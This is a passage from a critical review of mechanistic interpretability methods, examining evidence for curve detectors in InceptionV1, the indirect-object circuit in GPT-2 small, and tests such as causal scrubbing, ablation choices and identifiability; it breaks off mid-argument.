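But this causal link holds for the optimised image, which looks very different from a photograph. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether such images show how networks process ordinary ones. They reasoned that a good optimised image of a cat should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Their benchmark was the similarity between the activations for different photographs of the same class. The networks processed the optimised images along largely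 different paths from the photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a correct reading of these images without already knowing a lot about the network. This makes the reasoning circular again, since researchers use the images to learn how the network works. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so the paths have less room to diverge, but the optimised images alone can't show that the label holds for photographs.

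### Photographs and blind labelling

The team studied one of the ten neurons, 3b:379, most closely. It was active on about 11% of patches from the training images. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. But many of the patches that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so someone who looked only at those patches could reasonably have called it a clock detector.

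Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then sorted more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. He sampled a fixed number at random from each band of 100 units of activation, so that the rare strong responses were well represented. His four categories were curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (turned by more than 45 degrees) and unrelated images. The categories matched different levels of activation well.

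He was blinded to the neuron's activity, so it couldn't sway him to call a doubtful patch a curve. But the hypothesis still shaped his categories. He defined a curve partly by its similarity to the neuron's optimised image, and he had no category for clocks. If the neuron had detected round man-made objects, he would still have labelled many patches showing them as curves.

The good match also depends on the sampling. Strong activations are so rare that, at their natural frequencies, most of the patches Cammarata called curves are ones where the neuron was weakly active or inactive. The team thought this was at least partly due to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They proposed weighting each activation by its size, using the formula for the average activation:

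E[a] = Σ pᵢ aᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of patches in band i and aᵢ is the typical activation in that band. If 10% of patches have an activation of 20 and 0.5% have an activation of 400, each group contributes 2 to the average, although the first group is twenty times as common. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation.

The team took this as consistent with the label and attributed the rest to labelling errors or misfires on noisy images. But 55% is hard to interpret without a comparison. If Cammarata had labelled patches for a neuron that responds to any sharp boundary, the figure might have been 10% or 50%. The 55% would be much stronger evidence for the label if that figure were 10%.

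### The curves that the labeller missed

Many patches activated the neuron although Cammarata had seen no curve in them. He had trouble judging the subtle cases, because after hundreds of curves he began to see afterimages. To find out what had activated the neuron, the team used attribution, which divides an activation into the contributions of earlier neurons. Before the step that replaces negative values with zero, the activation is a weighted sum:

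z = Σ wᵢ xᵢ + b

The contribution of earlier neuron i is its activation xᵢ times the weight wᵢ, and b is a constant. The team generated images that would strongly activate the earlier neurons with large contributions, positive or negative, and many showed subtle curves. They concluded that in these cases 3b:379 detected curves better than a person.

This step is largely circular. Suppose the neuron adds up the outputs of five earlier neurons that detect short arcs, arranged along a curve. One patch contains a faint continuous curve, and another contains five unrelated fragments that happen to fall in the right places. Both patches produce the same five contributions, so both attribution images show a curve. The image shows how the neuron reached its activation, but not whether the patch contains anything that should count as a curve. Since the neuron was active on these patches and the labeller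 had seen no curve, reclassifying them could only improve agreement between the neuron and the labels.

Attribution was still informative in one way, because it could have shown that colour or texture neurons were responsible for the activation. To check whether the original labellers had missed curves, the team could have shown new labellers the same patches mixed with patches that did not activate the neuron. If the new labellers found subtle curves more often in the original patches, that would be evidence that the neuron detects curves, obtained without using its own weights to interpret the images.

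In his *Alignment Newsletter* summary of this research, Rohin Shah describes the first four techniques as not relying on circuits. That is true of the basic methods, but here the team used the circuit to correct the labels on photographs. Treating the corrected labels and the weights as separate support for "curve detector" therefore counts some of the evidence twice.

### Drawings and rotations

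The drawings avoid most of these problems. A program drew curves and varied their angle and radius, so nobody had to decide whether an image contained a curve, and nobody used the network to choose the images. The neuron's strongest responses to the drawings were up to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. The drawings had no clock faces, hands or numerals, so the neuron is very unlikely to be a clock detector.

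A large response to curves is also consistent with some broader labels. The neurons respond partly to straight edges in a narrow range of angles, so they could be detectors for any shape with an edge in the right direction. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines and gradually rounded them into curves. The responses grew as the shapes became rounder, which the curve label predicts and the broader one doesn't. If the responses hadn't grown, the experiment would have counted against the curve label. The team also found that tiny changes in a curve's angle or radius could change the response by several standard deviations, and they called the detectors fragile.

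For the rotation test, the team took photographs that activated one curve detector and rotated them. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron for the next angle rose. The fall isn't surprising, since almost any change to photographs chosen for activating the first neuron might weaken its response. The rise is better evidence because the team didn't use the second neuron to choose the photographs. It supports the claim that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, but it doesn't establish that the thing is a curve, since detectors for any rotated shape would behave the same way.

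Olah and colleagues say that the family spans all angles, but in their own plots of responses to drawn curves, the ten neurons left two large gaps and some smaller ones. The team suggested that the gaps were partly due to another kind of neuron, the double curve detector, which responds to curves at two different angles.

### Reading the weights

The connection between an early curve detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. The positive weights form a curve across the grid when the two detectors have similar angles, and the weights along that curve are negative when the angles are opposing. Olah and colleagues interpret this pattern as an algorithm that checks, at each point along a possible curve, for a smaller curve running in the same direction.

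Reading the weights this way requires labels for the earlier neurons, but the labels don't guarantee that the weights will make sense. If the labels were wrong, we would have no particular reason to expect the positive weights to lie along a curve, or the pattern to turn with the detector's angle. This pattern is therefore evidence for the labels taken together. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm is complete, since Olah and colleagues admit that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

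A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread examined virtual weights, which describe the effective connections between parts of a transformer, and found helpful and harmful ones at every size. Someone reading the raw weights may therefore miss small connections that matter and notice large ones that don't matter on real data. Pruning the least effective 70% raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats, so most of the connections were dispensable, but their size didn't show which ones. InceptionV1 is a different kind of network, and its curve circuits may be easier to read, but the same check would be worth making there.

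The argument from later neurons adds less, because those neurons need labels too. For example, a neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, seemed to be a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. The team then found that in photographs it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and decided that "tilted circle detector" was a better label, which they called a judgement call. Either label fits the claim that later neurons use curve detectors to detect curved things, so this neuron could hardly have been evidence against that claim.

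### A replacement written by hand

For the seventh argument, the team tried to build the circuit themselves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-made network that reimplements the algorithm the team had found. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah puts the total at around 50,000 parameters and reports that one author set them without looking at the original network.

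The algorithm starts with simple filters for edges at particular angles. These combine into detectors for rough lines, then for better lines and early curves, and finally for full curves. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the line or curve that the next neuron should detect. Since the neurons for different angles are rotated copies of each other, the author could write one pattern and rotate it. Shah estimates that this symmetry leaves about one-fiftieth as much to understand.

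Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial and natural neurons on drawn curves over a range of angles and radii. They say the artificial neurons "approximate" the natural ones, a fairly loose standard. Shah adds that the artificial ones lacked the natural neurons' robustness to colours and textures.

This is good evidence that the team understood a way to detect curves. A verbal account can leave out a necessary step without anyone noticing, but a network missing that step will probably fail. The author also worked without the original, so he couldn't just copy numbers he didn't understand.

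The rough match between the hand-made and original neurons is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves in the same way. Even if InceptionV1 used a quite different algorithm, the two would roughly match, because the hand-made algorithm works and the original neurons also respond to drawn curves, as earlier tests had shown. A close match in the details, such as how quickly the response falls as a curve turns, would be harder to explain if the algorithms differed, and so would a match at the intermediate layers.

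The failure on colours and textures shows where the account is incomplete. Some of the smaller weights that the team didn't understand may make the original network robust to them. One could test this by adding these weights to the hand-made network in groups and checking whether its responses to photographs improve.

### Neurons that nobody expected

Curves are an obvious thing to look for, since neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals. A sceptic could say that the team found curve detectors because they went looking for them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly answers this objection. While going through the early layers of InceptionV1, the team unexpectedly found fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth or blurry texture on the other.

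These neurons responded to changes in texture both at object boundaries and where there was no boundary, so the team rejected the obvious guess that they detect the edges of objects. The guess was obvious because a sharp object often stands in front of a blurry background. The team then drew patterns with different frequencies on the two sides, varying the angle and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle.

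The incoming weights supported this account in a less circular way than usual, because the team separately checked what the earlier neurons responded to before using them to explain the detectors. The strongest connections to every detector came from the same two groups of earlier neurons, and the detectors combined these groups in different spatial arrangements. The optimised images suggested that one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones. The team then tested each group on drawn patterns with a single frequency, and both responded as predicted.

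One prediction failed. An earlier neuron seemed to detect contrasts between textures, so the team would have expected a stripe of positive weights down the middle of its connection to a particular high-low frequency detector. Instead, it contributed like the other high-frequency neurons. The team suggested that perhaps it responds more strongly to high frequencies. This explanation is plausible, but it was made to fit the result and needs to be tested separately.

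These neurons seem to help later ones detect object boundaries. Eight of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to them take part in some form of boundary detection. The team also found similar detectors in several other networks, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers, so the family isn't unique to InceptionV1.

The surprise makes it less likely that the team's expectations produced the result, but it doesn't remove the bias towards neurons that people can describe. A researcher who examines thousands of neurons will remember the unexpected ones that eventually made sense and won't write an article about the ones that never did.

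### One neuron with several apparent meanings

The main warning about labels based on examples came from research on language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, found that a neuron in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something much more complicated. The pattern in what activates the neuron can also differ between datasets, so someone who used only one dataset could arrive at a clear and convincing label with no sign that anything was wrong.

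The same effect appears for linear combinations of neurons, so researchers can't avoid it by interpreting directions instead. When a method looks for features in combinations of neurons, a convincing set of examples doesn't show that it has found the right features.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons for the illusion. One is the geometry of BERT's internal representations. If sentences with related meanings lie close together, the sentences furthest along almost any direction will tend to resemble each other. The other is that each dataset covers only a narrow part of the sentences people could write. A neuron that responds to something complicated can look simple on a dataset with only one kind of example. Blind labelling doesn't help with this, because an annotator could correctly describe what the sentences share and still be wrong about the neuron.

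The evidence for curve detectors is less vulnerable to this problem. The team sampled photographs at all levels of activation, and the drawings served as a second, very different dataset. But all the photographs came from ImageNet, which InceptionV1 was trained on. It would be easy to repeat the blind labelling with X-rays, satellite images or cartoons, and a label that still fit would be considerably more convincing.

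*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) shows how later researchers have tried to avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote a particular next word, which should be easier to label consistently than neurons in general. It draws prompts from the Pile, a collection of many smaller text datasets, and each set of top prompts came from at least two of these datasets. This is an improvement, but two sources are not many, and the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in certain contexts. The study also examined only the neurons' highest activations.

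### Curve detectors after sparse autoencoders

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to the original network. Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at angles the ten neurons didn't cover. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves that Olah's team had used, so the evidence didn't depend only on whether the features looked sensible.

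This mostly supports the old label but casts doubt on whether individual neurons are the right parts to label. The ten neurons do respond to curves, but the network also seems to represent curves through combinations of neurons, which anyone studying one neuron at a time would miss. Gorton calls the paper a very early report and doesn't claim to show systematically that its examples are typical.

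To guard against the BERT illusion, Gorton also sampled images from ten evenly spaced bands of activation, not just the top one. This would reveal a second meaning at weaker activations, but not one that appears only on other kinds of image, because all the photographs again came from ImageNet.

The double curve detectors are a harder case. An SAE split one of these neurons mainly into three features: a curve at one angle, a curve at the other, and a double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty on total feature activation. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature became weaker and the two single curve features became stronger.

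That result fits Gorton's suspicion, but it may also result from the penalty. If two single-curve features can already describe the activations, a penalty on using more will tend to remove a third, however the rest of the network uses the neuron. Calling the third feature an error because it isn't simple comes close to the experimenter's regress. A more direct test would be to change the activation for one angle at a time and see whether later layers respond differently to the two angles.

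## Intervention: the indirect object circuit and tests of faithfulness

Recordings can show that a neuron responds to curves without showing that the rest of the network uses the response. To check, researchers change activations and see what happens to the output. They have examined one circuit most closely this way, the circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), and others have since used it to try out many of the field's tests, with mixed results.

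### The task and the heads

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the expected next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object, while John is the subject. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling the gaps with common first names, places and objects. The indirect object is the first name in the opening clause of some prompts and the second in others.

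They measured success by the logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and "Mary" scored higher than "John" on 99.3% of the prompts.

Their explanation is that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assign this work to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups:

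| Group | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Notice at the second "John" that the name has already appeared |
| Induction heads | 4 | Notice the same thing using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
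| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

A head attends to a word when it gives that word's position a high weight. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", where the previous token heads have recorded that the word before was "John". Both groups pass on the position of the first "John". At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads fetch this information and make the name movers attend mostly to "Mary", which they then copy.

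Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's activation with one from another prompt, but only along chosen connections. This measures how much one component directly affects another. The other prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

They also tested some of the roles separately. If the name movers copy the name they attend to, they should do so for any name. The researchers took the internal state at a name, passed it through a head's output weights, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring words. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence for the label because most heads fail the test.

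The S-inhibition heads could have been passing on the repeated name, its position, or both. To separate these, the team patched in activations from prompts with different names in the same positions, or the same names in swapped positions. The results roughly fitted this formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it is reversed. T is 1 if the name information is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it points to the wrong one of the two names. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, which can't be deduced from the three-step algorithm.

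### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(M) be the average logit difference for the whole model M, and F(C) the average when researchers ablate every head outside the circuit C. Faithfulness requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the whole model's 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

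A small gap doesn't mean that the circuit includes everything the model uses. When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This is how they discovered the backup name movers. They therefore added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to behave alike after losing the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

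|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

C∖K means the circuit C without K. Suppose a model has two identical pathways for a task and a proposed circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but removing that pathway from both the circuit and the model makes the circuit fail, while the model can still do the task through the other pathway.

The team could not test every possible set K because there are too many. The gap was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But a search that added heads to K one at a time, choosing each to widen the gap, found a set with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore seriously incomplete by the team's own criterion, as they acknowledge.

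Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation. For each v, there should be a set K for which this quantity is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because 1% is small and the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which omits the backup and negative name movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so judging by faithfulness alone would favor it over the original circuit, which has twice as many heads. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, although the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

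### Where the presumed function comes in

These tests measure how well the circuit does what the researchers think it is for, and that idea had already shaped several of their choices.

In every template, the indirect object is also the only name that appears once. The prompts therefore can't distinguish a model that understands who is receiving the drink from one that picks the unrepeated name. Wang and colleagues' explanation describes something closer to the second, and they tested it by inserting an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John hands something over, so that both names appear twice. The model ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the increase wasn't caused simply by adding a sentence.

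This was a real test because the model could have kept choosing "Mary" almost every time. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. The model still preferred "Mary" on 77% of the prompts, so it must do more than discard repeated names.

The measure of success is also narrow, because the logit difference compares only two names. A prompt counts as correct even if a third word has the highest score. The average probability of the right name was just 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, far below 99.3%. Since the model is the same, the difference presumably comes from the prompts or the scoring rule.

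The team ablated each head by replacing its activation with its average over prompts with three different names. This removes the information that one name is repeated but keeps the information that a name belongs in that position. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between names once it is going to produce one. The team also left every MLP block intact, and the model couldn't do the task when they ablated all the MLP blocks after the first. Reaching 87% therefore takes 26 heads plus all the MLP blocks.

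The heads' names also carry assumptions, and renaming the heads wouldn't change the score on any of the three criteria. Earlier researchers had described induction heads as continuing repeated sequences, but in this circuit their output serves as a position signal, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how this works. They chose the eight backup name movers using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of these closely resemble name movers, and one mainly copies "John".

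### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) includes the proposed roles in the test by turning an explanation into a list of activations that should be interchangeable, then swapping as many of them as possible at once. For example, in the toy network for "Nobel Peace Prize", the score is C = max(0, A + B − D), where D is always 1, and the hypothesis is that A detects "Nobel" and B detects "Peace".

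1. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram and matches each step to a part of the network. Any part without a match is supposed to carry no relevant information. Here that is D.
2. She picks a prompt, such as "Nobel Peace", and starts from the output, C.
3. For A, the algorithm picks a random prompt that also has "Nobel" as its previous word, such as "Nobel chair". For B, it picks one whose current word is "Peace", such as "green Peace". For D, any prompt will do.
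4. It treats the inputs to A and B in the same way, working back to the words. If A depends only on the previous word, for example, the current word that feeds into A can come from any prompt.
5. It calculates the output from these mixed activations, repeats the process for many prompts, and compares the average performance with the original network's.

If the hypothesis is right, A, B and D are still 1 and so is C. But if B instead detects the whole phrase "Nobel Peace", it is 0 on "green Peace", so C falls to max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and the false label lowers the score. The faithfulness score would not have revealed that the label was false.

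Another advantage is that the method tests an explanation's implicit claims about what doesn't matter, which people rarely spell out. Redwood Research replaces a component's activations with those from other prompts, rather than with zeros, because the claim is only that the component carries no relevant information about this particular prompt. Later components may still need its usual values, as C needs the constant from D.

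Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored each version of their explanation on a scale where 100% is the model's original performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. Two partial versions recovered 88% and 84%, but the full version recovered only 72%, because more specific claims allow more swaps and can be wrong in more ways.

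For a two-layer language model that continues repeated sequences, the first explanation recovered 35%. The researchers then allowed information to travel along more paths and treated three heads specially, which raised the score to 86%. Part of this improvement probably reflects a better understanding, but part was bound to happen because a hypothesis that rules out fewer paths permits fewer swaps. A hypothesis that everything matters would score 100% and explain nothing, so the 86% means little unless we know how much the final hypothesis still rules out.

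Redwood Research lists several other limits. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data, such as "Nobel" and a capital letter in the toy network's prompts. It swaps activations only when the hypothesised values match exactly, which makes continuous quantities hard to test. An incomplete explanation can also pass. A model may have a useful rule along with components that counteract it, such as the negative name movers. On prompts where the rule works, scrubbing those components improves performance, which can hide the damage from scrubbing something else the explanation leaves out. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most.

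It is also unclear what counts as a good score. In a comment a few months after publication, one of the authors admitted being confused about what the scores meant. Another commenter worried that the method's standard for a legitimate circuit is too strict. Buck Shlegeris, also an author, later described the results for the IOI circuit as mediocre and said that this research led the team to abandon interpretability. His pessimism seems to go further than the scores justify, since a low score shows that the explanation contains a mistake but not how important the mistake is.

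Geiger (2025) has since described circuit analysis, activation patching and causal scrubbing in a single mathematical language, causal abstraction. This makes it easier to compare what each method assumes, though a researcher still has to supply the hypothesis.

### Six circuits under statistical test

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested how close six published circuits come to an ideal. Two were hard-coded circuits in tiny transformers that a program called Tracr built from written instructions. The other four came from trained models: the IOI circuit, one that continues repeated sequences (induction), one that completes a span of years with a later year (greater-than), and one that fills in argument names in Python documentation (docstring).

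Their equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. In symbols, it tests whether

|P(s(C) > s(M)) − 1/2| < ε

where s is the score on the task and ε is a small tolerance. The independence test removes the circuit and asks whether the performance of what remains is statistically unrelated to the performance of the full model. If it is related, the circuit has left out some relevant information. The minimality test removes one connection at a time from the circuit. It compares the effect with that of removing a connection from a random path that the researchers have added, which they assume does nothing useful.

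| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The hard-coded circuits show that a correct circuit can pass the tests, so the failures aren't simply because the tests are impossible to pass. But Tracr networks are unusually tidy, and a trained model may spread a computation over many components. In that case, even the best short description of the computation would fail.

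The null hypothesis of each test is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit can also pass because there is too little data to reject it. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

The IOI circuit's failure on Shi and colleagues' minimality test doesn't contradict the result of Wang and colleagues, who removed backups before testing a head. Shi and colleagues removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, so a connection with a good backup can look useless in their test even though the model normally uses it.

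Shi and colleagues also compared the discovered circuits with random subnetworks and concluded that they are far from random. But performing better than random components is only weak evidence for an explanation. In two of the discovered circuits, removing 20% of the connections made little difference.

### Changing the ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same method.

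They then varied the method for the IOI circuit. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating heads at every position rather than only at positions outside the circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as particular connections at particular positions, so ablating only the other connections matches their hypothesis best. The median score in that version was well over 100%, so the circuit usually gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

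Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.25 for both model and circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages first and got much higher scores. They also found that the circuit matched the model fairly well on average but badly on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These extreme scores exaggerate the problem, because they occur when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also covered a wide range.

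Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. One of the Tracr networks calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input of the same length. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under patching from another input, which leaves it unchanged. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

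This defence is reasonable when circuits differ because researchers asked different questions. It doesn't justify trying several ablations and reporting only the one that gives a circuit a convincing score. A researcher who did that would be choosing her instrument by its result, as in the experimenter's regress. Choosing the ablation in advance would avoid this, and reporting several would show how much the score depends on the choice.

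### Patching through a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as a single direction in its activations. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can produce exactly the predicted change in behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units:

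h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first follows the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which makes the units (1, 0, 1). She then patches in activations from a run on 5, where the units are (5, 0, 5), but only along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The runs differ along that direction only because of h₁, but the patch adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. She might conclude that this direction carries the input, although the working unit h₃ hasn't changed.

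Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP block between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers for a direction that encodes which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching it has the desired effect. Patching the resulting direction reduced the logit difference in favor of the correct name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the entire block raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

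In the residual stream, by contrast, the search found a direction with an effect of 140.7%, and the effect was still 127.5% after the equivalent check. So the check doesn't reject every direction, and researchers can use it to decide which ones to study further.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. It also attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The original paper gives the first objection some support by acknowledging that its toy example depends on the choice of axes. A rotation of the hidden units turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one that carries the input.

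Makelov and colleagues answer that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also consider whether the block contains two real signals that normally cancel out, but find it implausible that this would happen in so many blocks. The dispute is partly about what counts as an illusion. But if patching one direction in a block has a large effect and patching the whole block has almost none, the first result is poor evidence that the block normally carries the information. That evidence is weaker still if a search chose the direction because it had that effect.

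### Why errors are the harder test

The tests so far mostly measure whether a circuit gets the task right. In September 2026, Zhang asked whether circuits also make the same mistakes as the model. The IOI circuits almost always agreed with GPT-2 small when it was right, but they agreed with it on fewer than half of its errors.

A rule that always gives the correct name contains no information about GPT-2 small, but it would agree with the model slightly more often than Wang and colleagues' circuit does. The rule would match the model on every prompt the model gets right and on none that it gets wrong. The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, so the rule would agree with it 99.1% of the time. The circuit matched about 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors, so it would agree about 98.8% of the time.

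Any system that can do the task should agree with the model where the model is correct, even if it works differently. Agreement on mistakes is more informative, because the ability to do the task doesn't determine which mistakes a system makes. There were only two names to choose from, so random guessing would have matched about half of the model's errors. The circuits matched fewer because they often gave the right answer where the model didn't.

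One objection is that models tend to make mistakes when the two names have nearly equal scores, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit could change the answer. To test this, Zhang compared errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close. This reduced the gap between how often circuits matched correct answers and errors in several multiple-choice science settings, but a gap remained in every IOI comparison. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. In one science setting, 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. One docstring circuit showed the opposite pattern, matching 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers.

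The errors may also come from outside the mechanism for choosing names. Zhang tested this by searching for heads that would restore the errors, then testing the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Adding heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions reached at most 41.3% agreement on errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reached 20.4%.

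Many of these errors passed through the original circuit. Zhang took the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced and changed the information that the added heads collected from the object, for example from "bone" to "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases. When Zhang held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So the object can influence which name these heads suppress, although their proposed role involves only the repeated name. Zhang doesn't know which property of the objects matters.

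### What intervention cannot settle

Interventions break the circle in which labels can be checked only against other labels. Wang and colleagues expected the circuit to stop working when they removed the name movers, but it kept working, and this result did not depend on what they had called those heads. Testing on new prompts, as Zhang did with the additional heads, also addresses double dipping.

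But researchers still have to decide what the circuit is for before they can measure an effect. In the IOI research, this decision determined which sentences to use, which two names to compare, and what information to leave in place during an ablation. An intervention can show that a head affects the chosen measure on the chosen prompts, but a different description of the head may fit the same result. Causal scrubbing tests the descriptions, but only against alternatives that the data can distinguish.

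The S-inhibition heads show how researchers can reduce this part of the circularity. Thirteen of the 15 original templates contained objects, but researchers had no reason, given their explanation, to vary the objects separately, and little reason, given their measure of success, to study the rare wrong answers. The object's influence became visible only when Zhang required the circuit to reproduce the model's behavior, including its failures at the task the researchers had assigned to it.

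## How many explanations pass the same tests

The object's influence on the S-inhibition heads went unnoticed for years because an explanation that left it out could pass the usual tests. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so it is hard to measure how many would pass a given set of tests. Méloux and colleagues could count them because they trained networks with only a handful of neurons.

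Their question was about identifiability. Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable under a set of tests if no incompatible explanation also passes them. Circuit researchers seldom say that they assume their explanations are identifiable, but Méloux and colleagues list papers that describe discovering "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one.

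### Listing the explanations of a small network

Their main example is XOR, a task where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each until it computed XOR perfectly.

Méloux and colleagues first took the where-then-what route. They tested every possible sub-network with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of these circuits always gave the right answer. They then labelled the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and kept every labelling that was a consistent mapping, meaning that each gate's value always matched the translated activation of its neuron. The paper's illustration shows 25 labellings that fit exactly, while its text gives an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but by either count, many labellings pass the same test.

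They also tried the what-then-where approach with only two candidate algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms had perfect mappings in the network, 159 in total.

A second XOR network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many labellings. In this circuit, two neurons in the second hidden layer, L and R, feed into the output.

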